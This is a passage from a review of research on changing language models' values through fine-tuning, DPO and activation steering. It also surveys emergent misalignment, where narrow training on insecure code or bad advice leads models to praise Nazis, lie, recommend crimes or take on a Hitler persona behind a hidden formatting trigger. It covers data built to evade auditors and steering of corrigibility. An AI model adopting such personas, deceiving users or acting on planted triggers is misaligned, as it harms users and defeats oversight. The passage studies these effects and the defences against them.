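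In the first version, Nie and colleagues blame a mismatch in content. The training statements for interpersonal conformity were about manners, such as saying please and thank you or smiling at strangers, but GPT-4o applied the same label to much deeper conflicts. In one, two friends who write fan fiction together fall out over a character and over how much feedback the writer keeps asking for, and good manners have little bearing on who is at fault. The match was much better for dependability, which is part of benevolence in the later version. Its statements were about keeping promises and being there for friends, and a typical dilemma involved a borrowed car seat that workers threw out after a flood.

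This explanation is plausible for manners but doesn't account for the result on rules. In the first version, ratings for obeying rules fell by more than 2 points in every model, but the gains on the matching dilemmas were still 0.0, −0.5 and −1.3.

The later version looks at how the statements are worded. Some describe a value as something a person actively does, with verbs like "choose", "pursue", "create" or "help". Others describe restraint, deference or keeping things as they are, with words like "obey", "respect", "maintain" or "avoid". Nie and colleagues listed words of each kind, then had a language model rewrite statements of each kind as the other while keeping the value the same. To give two invented examples, "I respect the customs of my family" might become "I organise my family's holiday meal every year", and "I volunteer to lead new projects" might become "Leadership is important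 to me". Training on action-worded statements carried over to the dilemmas more reliably than training on the other kind.

So a survey can be fine for measuring a value but poor material for training. It is less clear that action makes the difference. The instructions for the active rewrites also asked for concrete first-person behaviour, while those for the passive rewrites suggested phrases like "X matters to me", so the two sets differed in how concrete they were as well as how active. The result for security also fits the theory poorly. "Safe", "stable", "cautious" and "protect" are all on the restraint list, but lowering security produced the largest gain in the study.

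Results with other training data also suggest that concrete examples help. When Adilazuarda and colleagues trained on survey answers alone, the adapter for a culture was often outscored on that culture's test by an adapter for another culture. They divided each adapter's score on its own culture's test by the best score any adapter reached on that test, so 1 is ideal. The average for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B was 0.76. Adding descriptions of social norms in everyday situations to the training data raised it to 0.89. The improvement was much smaller for Gemma-2-9B (0.81 to 0.83) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.92 to 0.94).

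Training on concrete choices doesn't guarantee transfer either. *RobotValues* (2026) reports the reverse experiment, in which Qwen3-VL-2B was trained to choose what a household robot should do when told to put a certain value first. Its accuracy on new cases of that kind rose from 32% to 78%. On a different dataset, where the model had to pick the response that fits a given Schwartz value, accuracy rose only from 48.0% to 53.5%. On Schwartz survey items, a score for how far the model's ratings move in the direction seen in people rose from 0.215 to 0.281. The model learned to follow instructions about values, which is a different skill from having changed priorities of its own, but the drop-off from familiar to unfamiliar tasks is similar.

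### Raising a value works less well

Nie and colleagues also trained the models to rate the target value higher. Here a negative Probability Gain indicates success, because the verdicts should move towards those of someone who cares a lot about the value. The weighted averages were −0.61 for Falcon, −3.61 for LLaMA and −2.11 for Qwen. All three shifts were in the right direction, but Qwen's was about a ninth the size of its shift when values were lowered, and LLaMA's was about a third.

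A likely reason is that the ratings had less room to rise than to fall. In the first version, Qwen's ratings of statements about the security of society fell by 3.93 points on average. No rating can go below 1, so their average must have started at 4.93 or higher and could have risen by little more than one point. The same may hold for the verdicts, since a model that already sides with the cautious person in most security dilemmas can't move much further in that direction.

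The asymmetry is an average and doesn't hold for every value. Qwen moved 11.89 points when the researchers raised self-direction, but only 8.72 when they lowered it. When they tried to raise security, both Qwen and Falcon moved about 2 points in the wrong direction. These results give little reason to be confident that the method can make a model more cautious, even though it made Qwen much less cautious.

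### Results in text games

In the later version, lowering the value placed on achievement had the clearest effect in the MACHIAVELLI text games, which makes sense because achievement is closest to what the games reward. The results for power were mixed, and Nie and colleagues now treat the games as a secondary test.

The first version gave them more weight. It changed several values at once, in combinations meant to produce a certain kind of player. The profile for minimising power cut Qwen's power total from 128 to 102 and its total for harm to others from 194 to 102, by far the largest effects in the games. But only one of the four components of the power total fell, the one labelled "utility" (from 185 to 104). Power over money, physical power and social power stayed about the same or rose slightly. Qwen clearly played differently after the training, but it is too broad to say that it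 sought less power.

Nie and colleagues designed another profile to produce the highest game score. It made LLaMA seek more power and commit more ethical violations, as intended, but its score fell from 114 to 107. They conclude that they had guessed wrongly about which values make a good player. This result suggests caution in working backwards from a desired behaviour to a set of values, because the assumed link between them can be wrong even when the training works as intended. Falcon hardly responded to any profile.

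### DPO and steering on the same statements

The later version compares SFT with DPO and activation steering. DPO and steering both need pairs of opposites, so a language model wrote an opposing sentence for each survey statement. In DPO, the opposing sentence was the rejected one for every value except the target. For steering, Nie and colleagues built a vector that points away from the target value and added it either at a layer's attention step or at the whole layer (block). The table shows the average Probability Gain over the same seven values.

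| Method | Falcon3 7B | LLaMA3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.08 | 10.58 | 18.50 |
| DPO | 1.13 | −3.59 | 0.29 |
| Steering at attention step | 0.09 | 0.72 | 1.18 |
| Steering at whole layer | −0.75 | 0.96 | −0.41 |

Some of these near-zero averages come from larger effects that cancel out, because the methods didn't reliably move the models in the intended direction. With DPO, Qwen gained 8.25 points on universalism and lost 8.25 on achievement. Steering at the attention step moved Qwen 8.10 points in the right direction on security. Steering at the whole layer moved LLaMA almost 16 points in the wrong direction on achievement.

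All three methods started from the same 594 statements, which is the right way to test what each can do with so little data. This set-up also reflects a real advantage of SFT, which needs no opposing sentences. But the comparison favoured SFT in several ways. SFT trained the models to answer a question with one short reply from a fixed set, which is also the format of the Reddit test, whereas DPO trained them to favour one whole sentence over another.

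The pairs may also be a problem. The instructions were to write a conflicting perspective without words like "not" or "never". Under that rule, the natural way to oppose a sentence about safety is to praise something else, such as adventure. Such a pair differs in stimulation as well as security, so a vector built from it will mix the two.

The poor results are also hard to interpret because Nie and colleagues report ratings of unseen statements only for SFT. If DPO and steering lowered those ratings too, the change failed to transfer. Otherwise, they never changed the value, and the Reddit results aren't evidence about transfer.

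Other work suggests that DPO can do better with different pairs. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, trained Qwen 3.5 9B to predict how people described in a short profile had answered the World Values Survey. Each DPO pair consisted of two real answers to the same question from people with contrasting backgrounds. On six questions outside the training data, accuracy started at 38.4% and rose 14.5 points with SFT and 14.6 points with DPO. This is good evidence that DPO can learn from survey answers as well as SFT can. We can't conclude much about values from it, though, because the model was predicting other people's answers, and both trained models scored only slightly above the 52.6% they would have reached by always giving the most common answer to each question.

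In a more closely related study, Poole and Jahanbakhsh also trained one DPO adapter per value, but they used pairs of full pieces of advice about a scenario in which two values conflict. One piece of advice in each pair expressed the value strongly and the other did not. Combined with a prompt that named the relevant values, these adapters matched people's value profiles better than any other method they tried, including the prompt alone. The test scenarios were of the same kind as the training data, so the study did not test whether training on survey statements carries over to quarrels.

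The same goes for steering. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) built steering vectors from pairs of examples that share a situation and differ only in what the person decides to do. They searched for the four layers where steering had the strongest effect and tuned its strength on separate examples. This shifted choices in new dilemmas, although Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B responded much more than other models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering with vectors for moral concerns changed scores on a moral questionnaire in 14 models, and that such steering also shifted answers to a Schwartz survey in the directions that theory predicts.

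Steering vectors are often unreliable on new kinds of input, so better pairs might not have improved their results on the Reddit dilemmas. Still, the comparison only shows that SFT is the best of the three methods when the training data is just a few hundred survey statements. Nobody has yet compared the three using pairs of realistic decisions.

### What changed between the two versions

The first version of the study used the strict weighting, and its gains were much smaller than the later version's gains under the same weighting.

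| Model | First version, 20 values | Later version, ten values, strict weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 0.87 | 6.13 |
| LLaMA3.1 8B | 2.89 | 9.74 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4 | 18.93 |

The earlier version had weaker results but made stronger claims. It called the method promising for aligning AI with human values in a way that "generalizes broadly to real-world scenarios". The later version describes the transfer as "strongly model- and value-dependent" and calls the Reddit dilemmas and the games proxies for behaviour. The later wording fits both sets of results better.

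Several things changed at once, so the reason the gains grew is unclear. Merging 20 values into ten gave most target values more training statements, and the adapters became twice as wide. Merging also hides differences within a value. In the first version, lowering concern for justice and equality gave Qwen a gain of 32.6, while lowering tolerance gave −4.7. The later version has a single score for universalism, which doesn't show whether that difference remains.

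Individual results changed even more than the averages. Lowering personal security moved Falcon 6.4 points the wrong way in the first version, while lowering security as a whole moved it 9.15 points the right way in the later one. For LLaMA, the gain on hedonism went from −48.7 to +15.5, both times on only 20 dilemmas. The paper's significance tests don't measure this instability. They use one trained adapter per value to test whether a result would hold up with other dilemmas, not how much it would change if someone trained the adapter again with slightly different settings. All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results also don't show whether larger models would respond more like Qwen or Falcon.

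## Small training sets that change values beyond their own subject

The survey training in Nie and colleagues' study often carried over too little, but narrow training can also carry over too much. Some models trained on a few thousand examples of insecure code or bad advice have praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. Testing only the value that a small training set was meant to change won't catch these wider effects.

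### Eighty answers for GPT-3

*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) describes an early attempt at OpenAI to change a model's values with very little data. The model was GPT-3, which at that point had only been pretrained. Solaiman and Dennison chose eight sensitive categories and wrote down the position they wanted the model to take on each, for example that human attractiveness is subjective. A professional writer then answered 80 questions in line with these positions, in 40 to 340 words each. Only ten of the questions dealt with categories where the model had done badly, such as "What makes a person beautiful?" The other 70 covered broad subjects like housing policy in San Francisco.

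Solaiman and Dennison tested the fine-tuned models on new questions about the sensitive categories. A program scored the answers for toxicity. Three people who didn't know which model had produced each answer rated, from 1 to 5, how well it matched the written positions. The fine-tuned models did better on both measures at sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the largest model improved most. Its scores on most ability tests stayed within 1% of the original model's.

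They also counted the words that models most often used to describe groups of people, and these results were more mixed. For men, "Gentleman" replaced "Hero" and "King". For Jewish people, "Intelligence" replaced "Holocaust", and although the new word is kinder, it is still a stereotype.

The control models were trained on 100 neutral snippets from books and Wikipedia. Their toxicity was between that of the original models and that of the values-trained models, so good prose explains some of the gain but not all of it. Because the snippets were not answers to questions, the comparison can't separate the effect of the chosen positions from the effect of learning to answer any question calmly and at length.

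### Emergent misalignment

Four years later, Betley and colleagues (2025) found a harmful kind of carry-over, called emergent misalignment, in which a narrow training set causes bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no warning about it. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

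Two controls did not produce broad misalignment. One trained the model on secure answers to the same requests. The other used the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Because the code was identical, the difference had to come from what it implied about the assistant, which was secretly sabotaging the user in the original data but helping with a legitimate request in the control.

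How often the model misbehaved depended on the questions. Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the team picked the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The 6% is the better estimate, but many later studies use only the eight questions. Most of these studies count an answer as misaligned if an LLM judge scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

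In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set caused more misalignment than insecure code did. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. When the training data mixed good and bad answers, mild misalignment appeared once about 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad.

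Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. They gave high scores to wrong answers. A model can therefore become broadly misaligned without imitating text written by a malicious author.

### Smaller models and smaller adapters

Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest set-up that still produces the effect. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, they found emergent misalignment in models as small as half a billion parameters, and training one rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix was enough to cause it. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix described earlier, such an adapter would train only 8,192 numbers. A 14-billion-parameter model could give misaligned answers 40% of the time and still be coherent 99% of the time. Their training sets contained bad medical advice, risky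 financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the misaligned share of answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, from 0% to 40.7%.

Training on insecure code has much less reliable effects. Schreiber and Goldstein replicated the original result in GPT-4o, then trained separate copies of 12 open-weight models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Each copy completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. The table shows how much worse the insecure-code copy of each model scored than the secure-code copy in each of two training runs.

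| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven models, of 4 to 120 billion parameters, showed no such effect. But when Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became significantly more misaligned, and the effect was stronger in the larger ones. Models of the size that most value research uses therefore seem to become misaligned when trained on bad advice but not when trained on insecure code.

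Models trained on insecure code don't always become more misaligned than models trained on insecure code that the user openly requests. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each kind of data. The copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the openly requested ("educational") version, so the difference was, if anything, the opposite of what would be expected.

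Format may explain part of the difference between code and advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote training sets from one format into another without changing their content, for example by turning a piece of medical advice into a small program that returns the same wrong answer. Changing the format alone cut the misalignment rate by about half on average. Most test questions ask for advice or an opinion, so training data written as advice resembles them more than code does.

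### Odd effects of harmless data

The examples don't have to be individually harmful. Dubiński and colleagues describe a later paper by Betley and colleagues on "weird generalization", which used 90 questions with answers that match Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. Each question came with an unusual formatting instruction, and the training set also contained 3,000 ordinary examples. GPT-4.1 still behaved normally in most conversations, but it took on Hitler's persona when a question included the formatting instruction. In Dubiński and colleagues' own runs, it called itself Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to standard test questions were misaligned.

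*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) replicates a similar case in Qwen3-14B. The training data only paired numbers with cities, such as 91 with "Danzig", and contained no nationalist text. The trained model still expressed German nationalism unprompted and brought up the country's imperial and Nazi past.

Reading a training set may not always reveal what it will teach a model, though a person who read the 90 answers about Hitler might spot the pattern. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes an automated search for training sets that look like ordinary post-training data but produce a behaviour that an auditing language model fails to predict. The search is difficult because adding examples of the behaviour strengthens it but also makes the data look less natural and the result less surprising.

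### A character the model already has

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning on bad advice can strengthen a character the model learned in pretraining. To predict text by many kinds of writers, a model has to represent many kinds of characters, including reckless and malicious ones. Strengthening a character who would give bad advice is one way for fine-tuning to make that advice more probable, and the character's other habits then show up in unrelated answers.

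A simple calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model gives 1% weight to a reckless character, who gives bad advice 90% of the time, and 99% weight to a careful one, who does so 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one piece of bad advice raises the reckless character's weight to 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0099), or about 48%. A second raises it to about 99%. These numbers are invented, and training by small changes to the weights need not follow Bayes' rule, but the example shows why what the advice implies about the speaker could matter more than its subject.

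One of the two main rival explanations is that fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the normal version after the same supervised training, so lost safety training can't be the whole explanation. The other is that misalignment spreads beyond the narrow task as a by-product of optimisation, because some of the weight changes that help with the task also affect other behaviour.

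Persona vectors offer a way to test the character explanation. A persona vector, like some value vectors, is a difference between average activations, in this case between answers that show a trait and answers that show its opposite (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026, *Shifting the Gradient*). Chen and colleagues (2025) built persona vectors for traits such as evil, sycophancy (flattery) and hallucination (making things up), and found that narrow fine-tuning moved models along these directions. The character explanation predicts this movement, but the correlation doesn't show that the movement causes the bad answers.

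Wang and colleagues came closer to showing a cause. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, each with its own direction. Of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad data and steered the model with each. Ten had especially strong effects. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotes from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the behavioural tests had not yet detected a problem.

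Similar features exist in open-weight models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined four such models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* and found that steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

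Nadaf tested whether the character exists in the model before fine-tuning. He had the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, any difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. The sets of directions he derived from these differences overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. This is the most direct evidence for the explanation, but it comes from one model. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so some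 of the drop to zero may have occurred because the bad examples had little effect of any kind.

### Evidence against a single evil character

Li and colleagues found that bad training made models more evil on prompts close to the training data, rather than equally evil everywhere. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the activations of the original model, before any bad training. Across 12 combinations of training set and model, with models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, the average rank correlation between this distance and how evil the answers were was −0.73. This figure is a little inflated because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best layer for each model. Still, models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

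The internal directions associated with misalignment can also differ between training sets. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from medical and financial advice were very similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from about 4% to 15%.

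These results rule out a single villainous character that appears in every context, but they are compatible with a weaker version of the explanation, in which training strengthens several characters and how strongly each one appears depends on the context. Wang and colleagues themselves found different mixtures of features after different training sets, with more sarcasm after obviously wrong advice. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) also supports this version. It tested two models on behaviours learned under a fixed opening instruction and found that the behaviours spread less the further that instruction moved the model from its default persona.

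No explanation yet predicts the results reliably. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), the same training on insecure code made some checkpoints (saved versions from different points in pretraining) more misaligned and others slightly safer. If the effect depends on a character stored in the model, that character may appear and disappear during pretraining.

### Undoing it with a few good examples

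If training strengthens a character the model already has, a little more training might restore its usual one. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, a different subject, reduced it to 0.5% in the same number of steps. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels even after more training.

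Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, first found an even quicker recovery in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, after about 40 examples of safe financial advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. The model may have learned to write long answers, which happened to be safer, rather than to give better advice. They didn't repeat OpenAI's experiment with matched lengths, so the figure of 120 may still be right for GPT-4o.

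Recovery can also be less complete than it looks. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful and harmless answers. It then passed the standard test almost perfectly, but misbehaved about ten times as often, though still only 0.41% of the time, when asked to answer in the form of Python code. Much more misalignment went undetected by the standard test when good data was mixed in from the start. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard test and 22.3% of the time with the Python format.

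### Keeping the training narrow

It would be better to prevent the spread, and the simplest way is to stop training earlier. When Schreiber and Goldstein checked models every few steps, they found that most had learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven training runs with emergent misalignment, they could stop in time and keep at least 90% of the narrow skill, but they could never do this with medical advice.

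Other work suggests that the medical case may be the more typical one. Across model families, sizes and training settings, *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that behaviour outside the training subject rises in step with behaviour inside it. Training less reduces both. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise tried different training schedules and found no strong case of a model that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned. Restricting the training to a model's last three layers did sometimes separate the two in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*

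Preventative steering, another method from Chen and colleagues, adds the vector for an unwanted trait, such as evil, to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The intuition is that the vector already supplies the evil in the bad examples, so the weights don't have to change to produce it. Grant and colleagues found that the vector also reversed the training signal along the evil direction, so the weights learned to push the other way. Removing this part of the signal weakened the defence but did not eliminate it, so the reversal explains only part of the effect.

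How much the method harms a model's performance is disputed. Chen and colleagues reported little or no loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, though one of their charts appears to show a fall from about 58% to 50% at a strength that cut the evil score only from about 90 to 50. In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, two of them, Chen and Arditi (2025), taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 new facts, which can also make a model more likely to invent things. Enough preventative steering to bring hallucination back to its original level left the MMLU score intact, but accuracy on the new facts was 79% instead of 93%. When they subtracted the vector after ordinary training instead, accuracy was only 37%.

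MMLU scores are a poor measure of what the method blocks. Grant and colleagues trained the same model on evil answers written entirely in capital letters. Steering strong enough to cut the evil score from 91.9 to 37.5 also cut the share of capitals from 99% to 51%, although writing in capitals is harmless. Higher strengths removed nearly all the evil and most of the capitals.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found that MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points in any series of tests on three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, but other measures changed far more. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering against hallucination left the hallucination score above 70% but reduced the success of requests for harmful content from 72.3% to 4.4%. This reduction was welcome but unintended, and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering against flattery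 slightly raised the success of such requests. Each result comes from a single run.

An alternative, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training and drops it afterwards. Samyani and colleagues (2026) found in *Preventative Steering Has Advantages over Inoculation* that preventative steering worked at least as well. But in two of their comparisons, the untreated models gave misaligned answers only 1.4% and 2.6% of the time on the usual eight questions, so a drop to zero is weak evidence that a method works.

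Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five kinds of defence. Preventative steering worked well in supervised training, but in reinforcement learning it could stop a model from learning at all. They got the best overall results by mixing in ordinary examples to which a misaligned model assigns much lower probability than an aligned one does. This method requires a misaligned model for comparison, but it interferes less with what the training is meant to teach.

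### Checking more than the target value

None of these experiments set out to change one of Schwartz's values, but some used risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports, which is uncomfortably close to what one might write to lower security and raise stimulation. The important difference is probably whether the advice deceives or harms the person who receives it. A friend who openly prefers adventure to savings is a different character from an adviser who hides the danger. Training on answers that admit the downsides of a bold choice should therefore be safer, although Nadaf's reversed result for code is a reason to test this.

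There also seems to be a trade-off between transfer and spread. Nie and colleagues used numerical ratings, which look nothing like a request for advice, and this may be one reason their effects were modest. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used full pieces of advice, which are closer to what users ask for. If Li and colleagues are right about distance, such data should transfer better, but any unintended lesson in it should also spread further.

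A developer who lowers the value a model places on security, and then measures only that, could conclude that the training worked even if the model has also become callous or dishonest. Measuring the other nine values would help, but a values survey doesn't test whether a model will recommend a crime such as bank robbery. A standard jailbreak test may also miss the problem. Rao and colleagues saw no strong signal on one, because emergent misalignment mostly shows up in harmful answers to harmless questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses a more suitable method. It scores eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, alongside ability, coherence and refusals, and compares each model with one trained on matching harmless data. It is also necessary to test more than one training run, since three of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models showed the effect of insecure code in only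 one of two runs.

Some test questions should resemble the training data on the surface. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. For a model trained on examples about savings to care less about security, the equivalent test would be to ask about friendship, health or honesty in a conversation that also mentions money.

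## Building a value vector from contrasting texts

Researchers build a value vector by comparing texts that express a value with texts that don't. Any other difference between the two sets, such as topic or tone, also ends up in the vector, so much of the work is keeping those differences out. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which a value vector does not, but it has a related weakness. Training on a narrow set of texts can teach a model more than the texts' subject.

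### The average difference

The simplest method is subtraction. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes a version with one pair of prompts, for example one that stands for love and one that stands for hate. The model processes both, and the vector is the difference between its activations at a chosen layer. But any two prompts also differ in ways that have nothing to do with love, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs:

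v = (1/n) Σ [ a(pᵢ, cᵢ⁺) − a(pᵢ, cᵢ⁻) ]

Here a stands for the activations at one layer, pᵢ is a prompt, cᵢ⁺ is a completion that shows the wanted behaviour, and cᵢ⁻ is one that shows its opposite. This method is called contrastive activation addition.

Panickssery and colleagues applied this method to behaviours such as flattery and refusal, rather than to Schwartz's values, in Llama 2 Chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each prompt was a question with two possible answers. For example, one question was whether the model would consent to a change that made it use more slang. The two texts in a pair were identical up to the last letter, A or B, and the researchers took the activations at that letter. The subject of the question is the same in both texts, so it cancels out, but the difference in letter remains. Activations always separated by letter as well as by behaviour, so if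 the wanted answer were always A, the vector would partly represent the letter A.

Building a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics card. On multiple-choice questions, adding the corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) vector to the 13-billion-parameter model raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The flattery vector had little effect on these questions, and adding it slightly lowered the average probability of the flattering answer, from 0.63 to 0.60. Larger multiples of the vectors made free-form answers noticeably worse.

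### A probe instead of an average

Jin and colleagues call their method ConVA, for controlled value vector activation. It uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations h how likely it is that a text expresses the value:

P(h) = σ(wᵀh + b)

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight from the list w, adds the results and a constant b, and maps the total to an estimate P between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b so that P is high for texts that express the value and low for texts that oppose it. The value vector, v = w/‖w‖, is w scaled to length one, and it points in the direction in which P rises fastest.

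A probe and an average difference can point in quite different directions. Suppose each text has only two activations, and the averages of the two groups differ by 2 on the first and by 1 on the second, so the average difference is (2, 1). Within each group, the first activation varies a lot (a variance of 4) and the second very little (0.25). If the activations are independent and bell-shaped within each group, the best linear probe divides each difference by that activation's variance, which gives (0.5, 4). This direction separates the groups well, but adding it to a text's activations barely changes the first one, where the groups' averages differ most.

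The evidence is mixed on whether average differences or probes produce better steering vectors. Han and colleagues trained probes that classified answers very accurately (an F1 of about 0.95), but steering with them was less effective than steering with average differences. At the same strength, average differences raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores on a values survey by 2.41 points and the probes' vectors raised them by 1.72. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were 1.45 and 0.88. Jin and colleagues got better results with ConVA than with contrastive addition, but ConVA also changes the steering strength and the number of layers steered, so the probe may not explain the improvement.

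Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, conclude that the directions that detect a value are not the ones that steer it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe vectors and the average-difference vectors were almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities of 0.01 to 0.09 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). However, the two kinds of vector came from different contrasts. The probes learned to recognise climate questions that involve a value, while the average differences compared the model's activations with and without an instruction to play someone who holds it. The two kinds also steered about equally well in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A judge found that steered answers emphasised the target value more than unsteered ones 55.5% of the time with the probe and 55.2% with the average difference, where 50% would mean no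 effect.

### How context gets into a vector

Jin and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for 100 sentences that promote security and, separately, for 100 that resist it. They then compared the 25 most frequent words in each set, leaving out common function words. Only three words appeared on both lists. The positive list included "online", "digital" and "financial", because many of the sentences were about computer security. The negative list included "social", "individual" and "policies". A vector built from these sentences would partly represent whether a text is about computers and money.

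A simplified calculation shows why more sentences of the same kind wouldn't help. Suppose a text's activations are the sum of a value part, +v or −v, and a context part c that covers everything else. The difference between the two averages is then

2v + (average c of positive texts − average c of negative texts)

A larger sample averages out accidental differences in context, but the term in brackets remains if one set is regularly about computers and the other is not. If each positive text has a negative partner with the same context, the term is zero. Real activations don't divide this neatly, but this is why pairing can matter more than the number of texts.

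For ConVA, GPT-4o therefore wrote the positive texts first, then a negative version of each in which the character does the opposite but the setting, grammar and sentence structure stay as close as possible. The instructions also required the negative texts to justify the character's behaviour rather than imply that it is wrong. Without this rule, the vector could pick up the difference between approval and disapproval. With paired texts, 17 of the 25 most frequent words appeared on both lists, including "family" and "financial". The words on only one list now had more to do with the value itself, such as "safe" and "peace" on one side and "freely" and "unpredictability" on the other. Three people checked 200 of the texts for the ten values and judged 95% to 99% of them suitable. Vectors from paired texts also steered Llama-2-7b-chat better than vectors from texts written separately.

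Word counts can miss subtler differences, so Jin and colleagues also checked which words each vector makes more likely in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Many fit well, such as "perseverance" for achievement and "indulge" for hedonism. But the readable words for benevolence were nearly all forms of "volunteer", which is a narrow idea of caring for people close to oneself. The list for security included "Installing", which may come from text about computers or alarm systems. The vectors they checked came from layer 31 of 32, and ConVA doesn't steer the last five layers, so the lists are only indirect evidence about the vectors it uses.

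### Whether 100 pairs are enough

The 100 pairs for each value came from four prompts that asked for 25 pairs each. The prompts varied whether the text was in the first or third person and whether it was a statement or a question. Jin and colleagues consider 100 pairs enough for every value they tested. Their evidence is mainly that the resulting vectors work and that earlier studies used sets of similar size.

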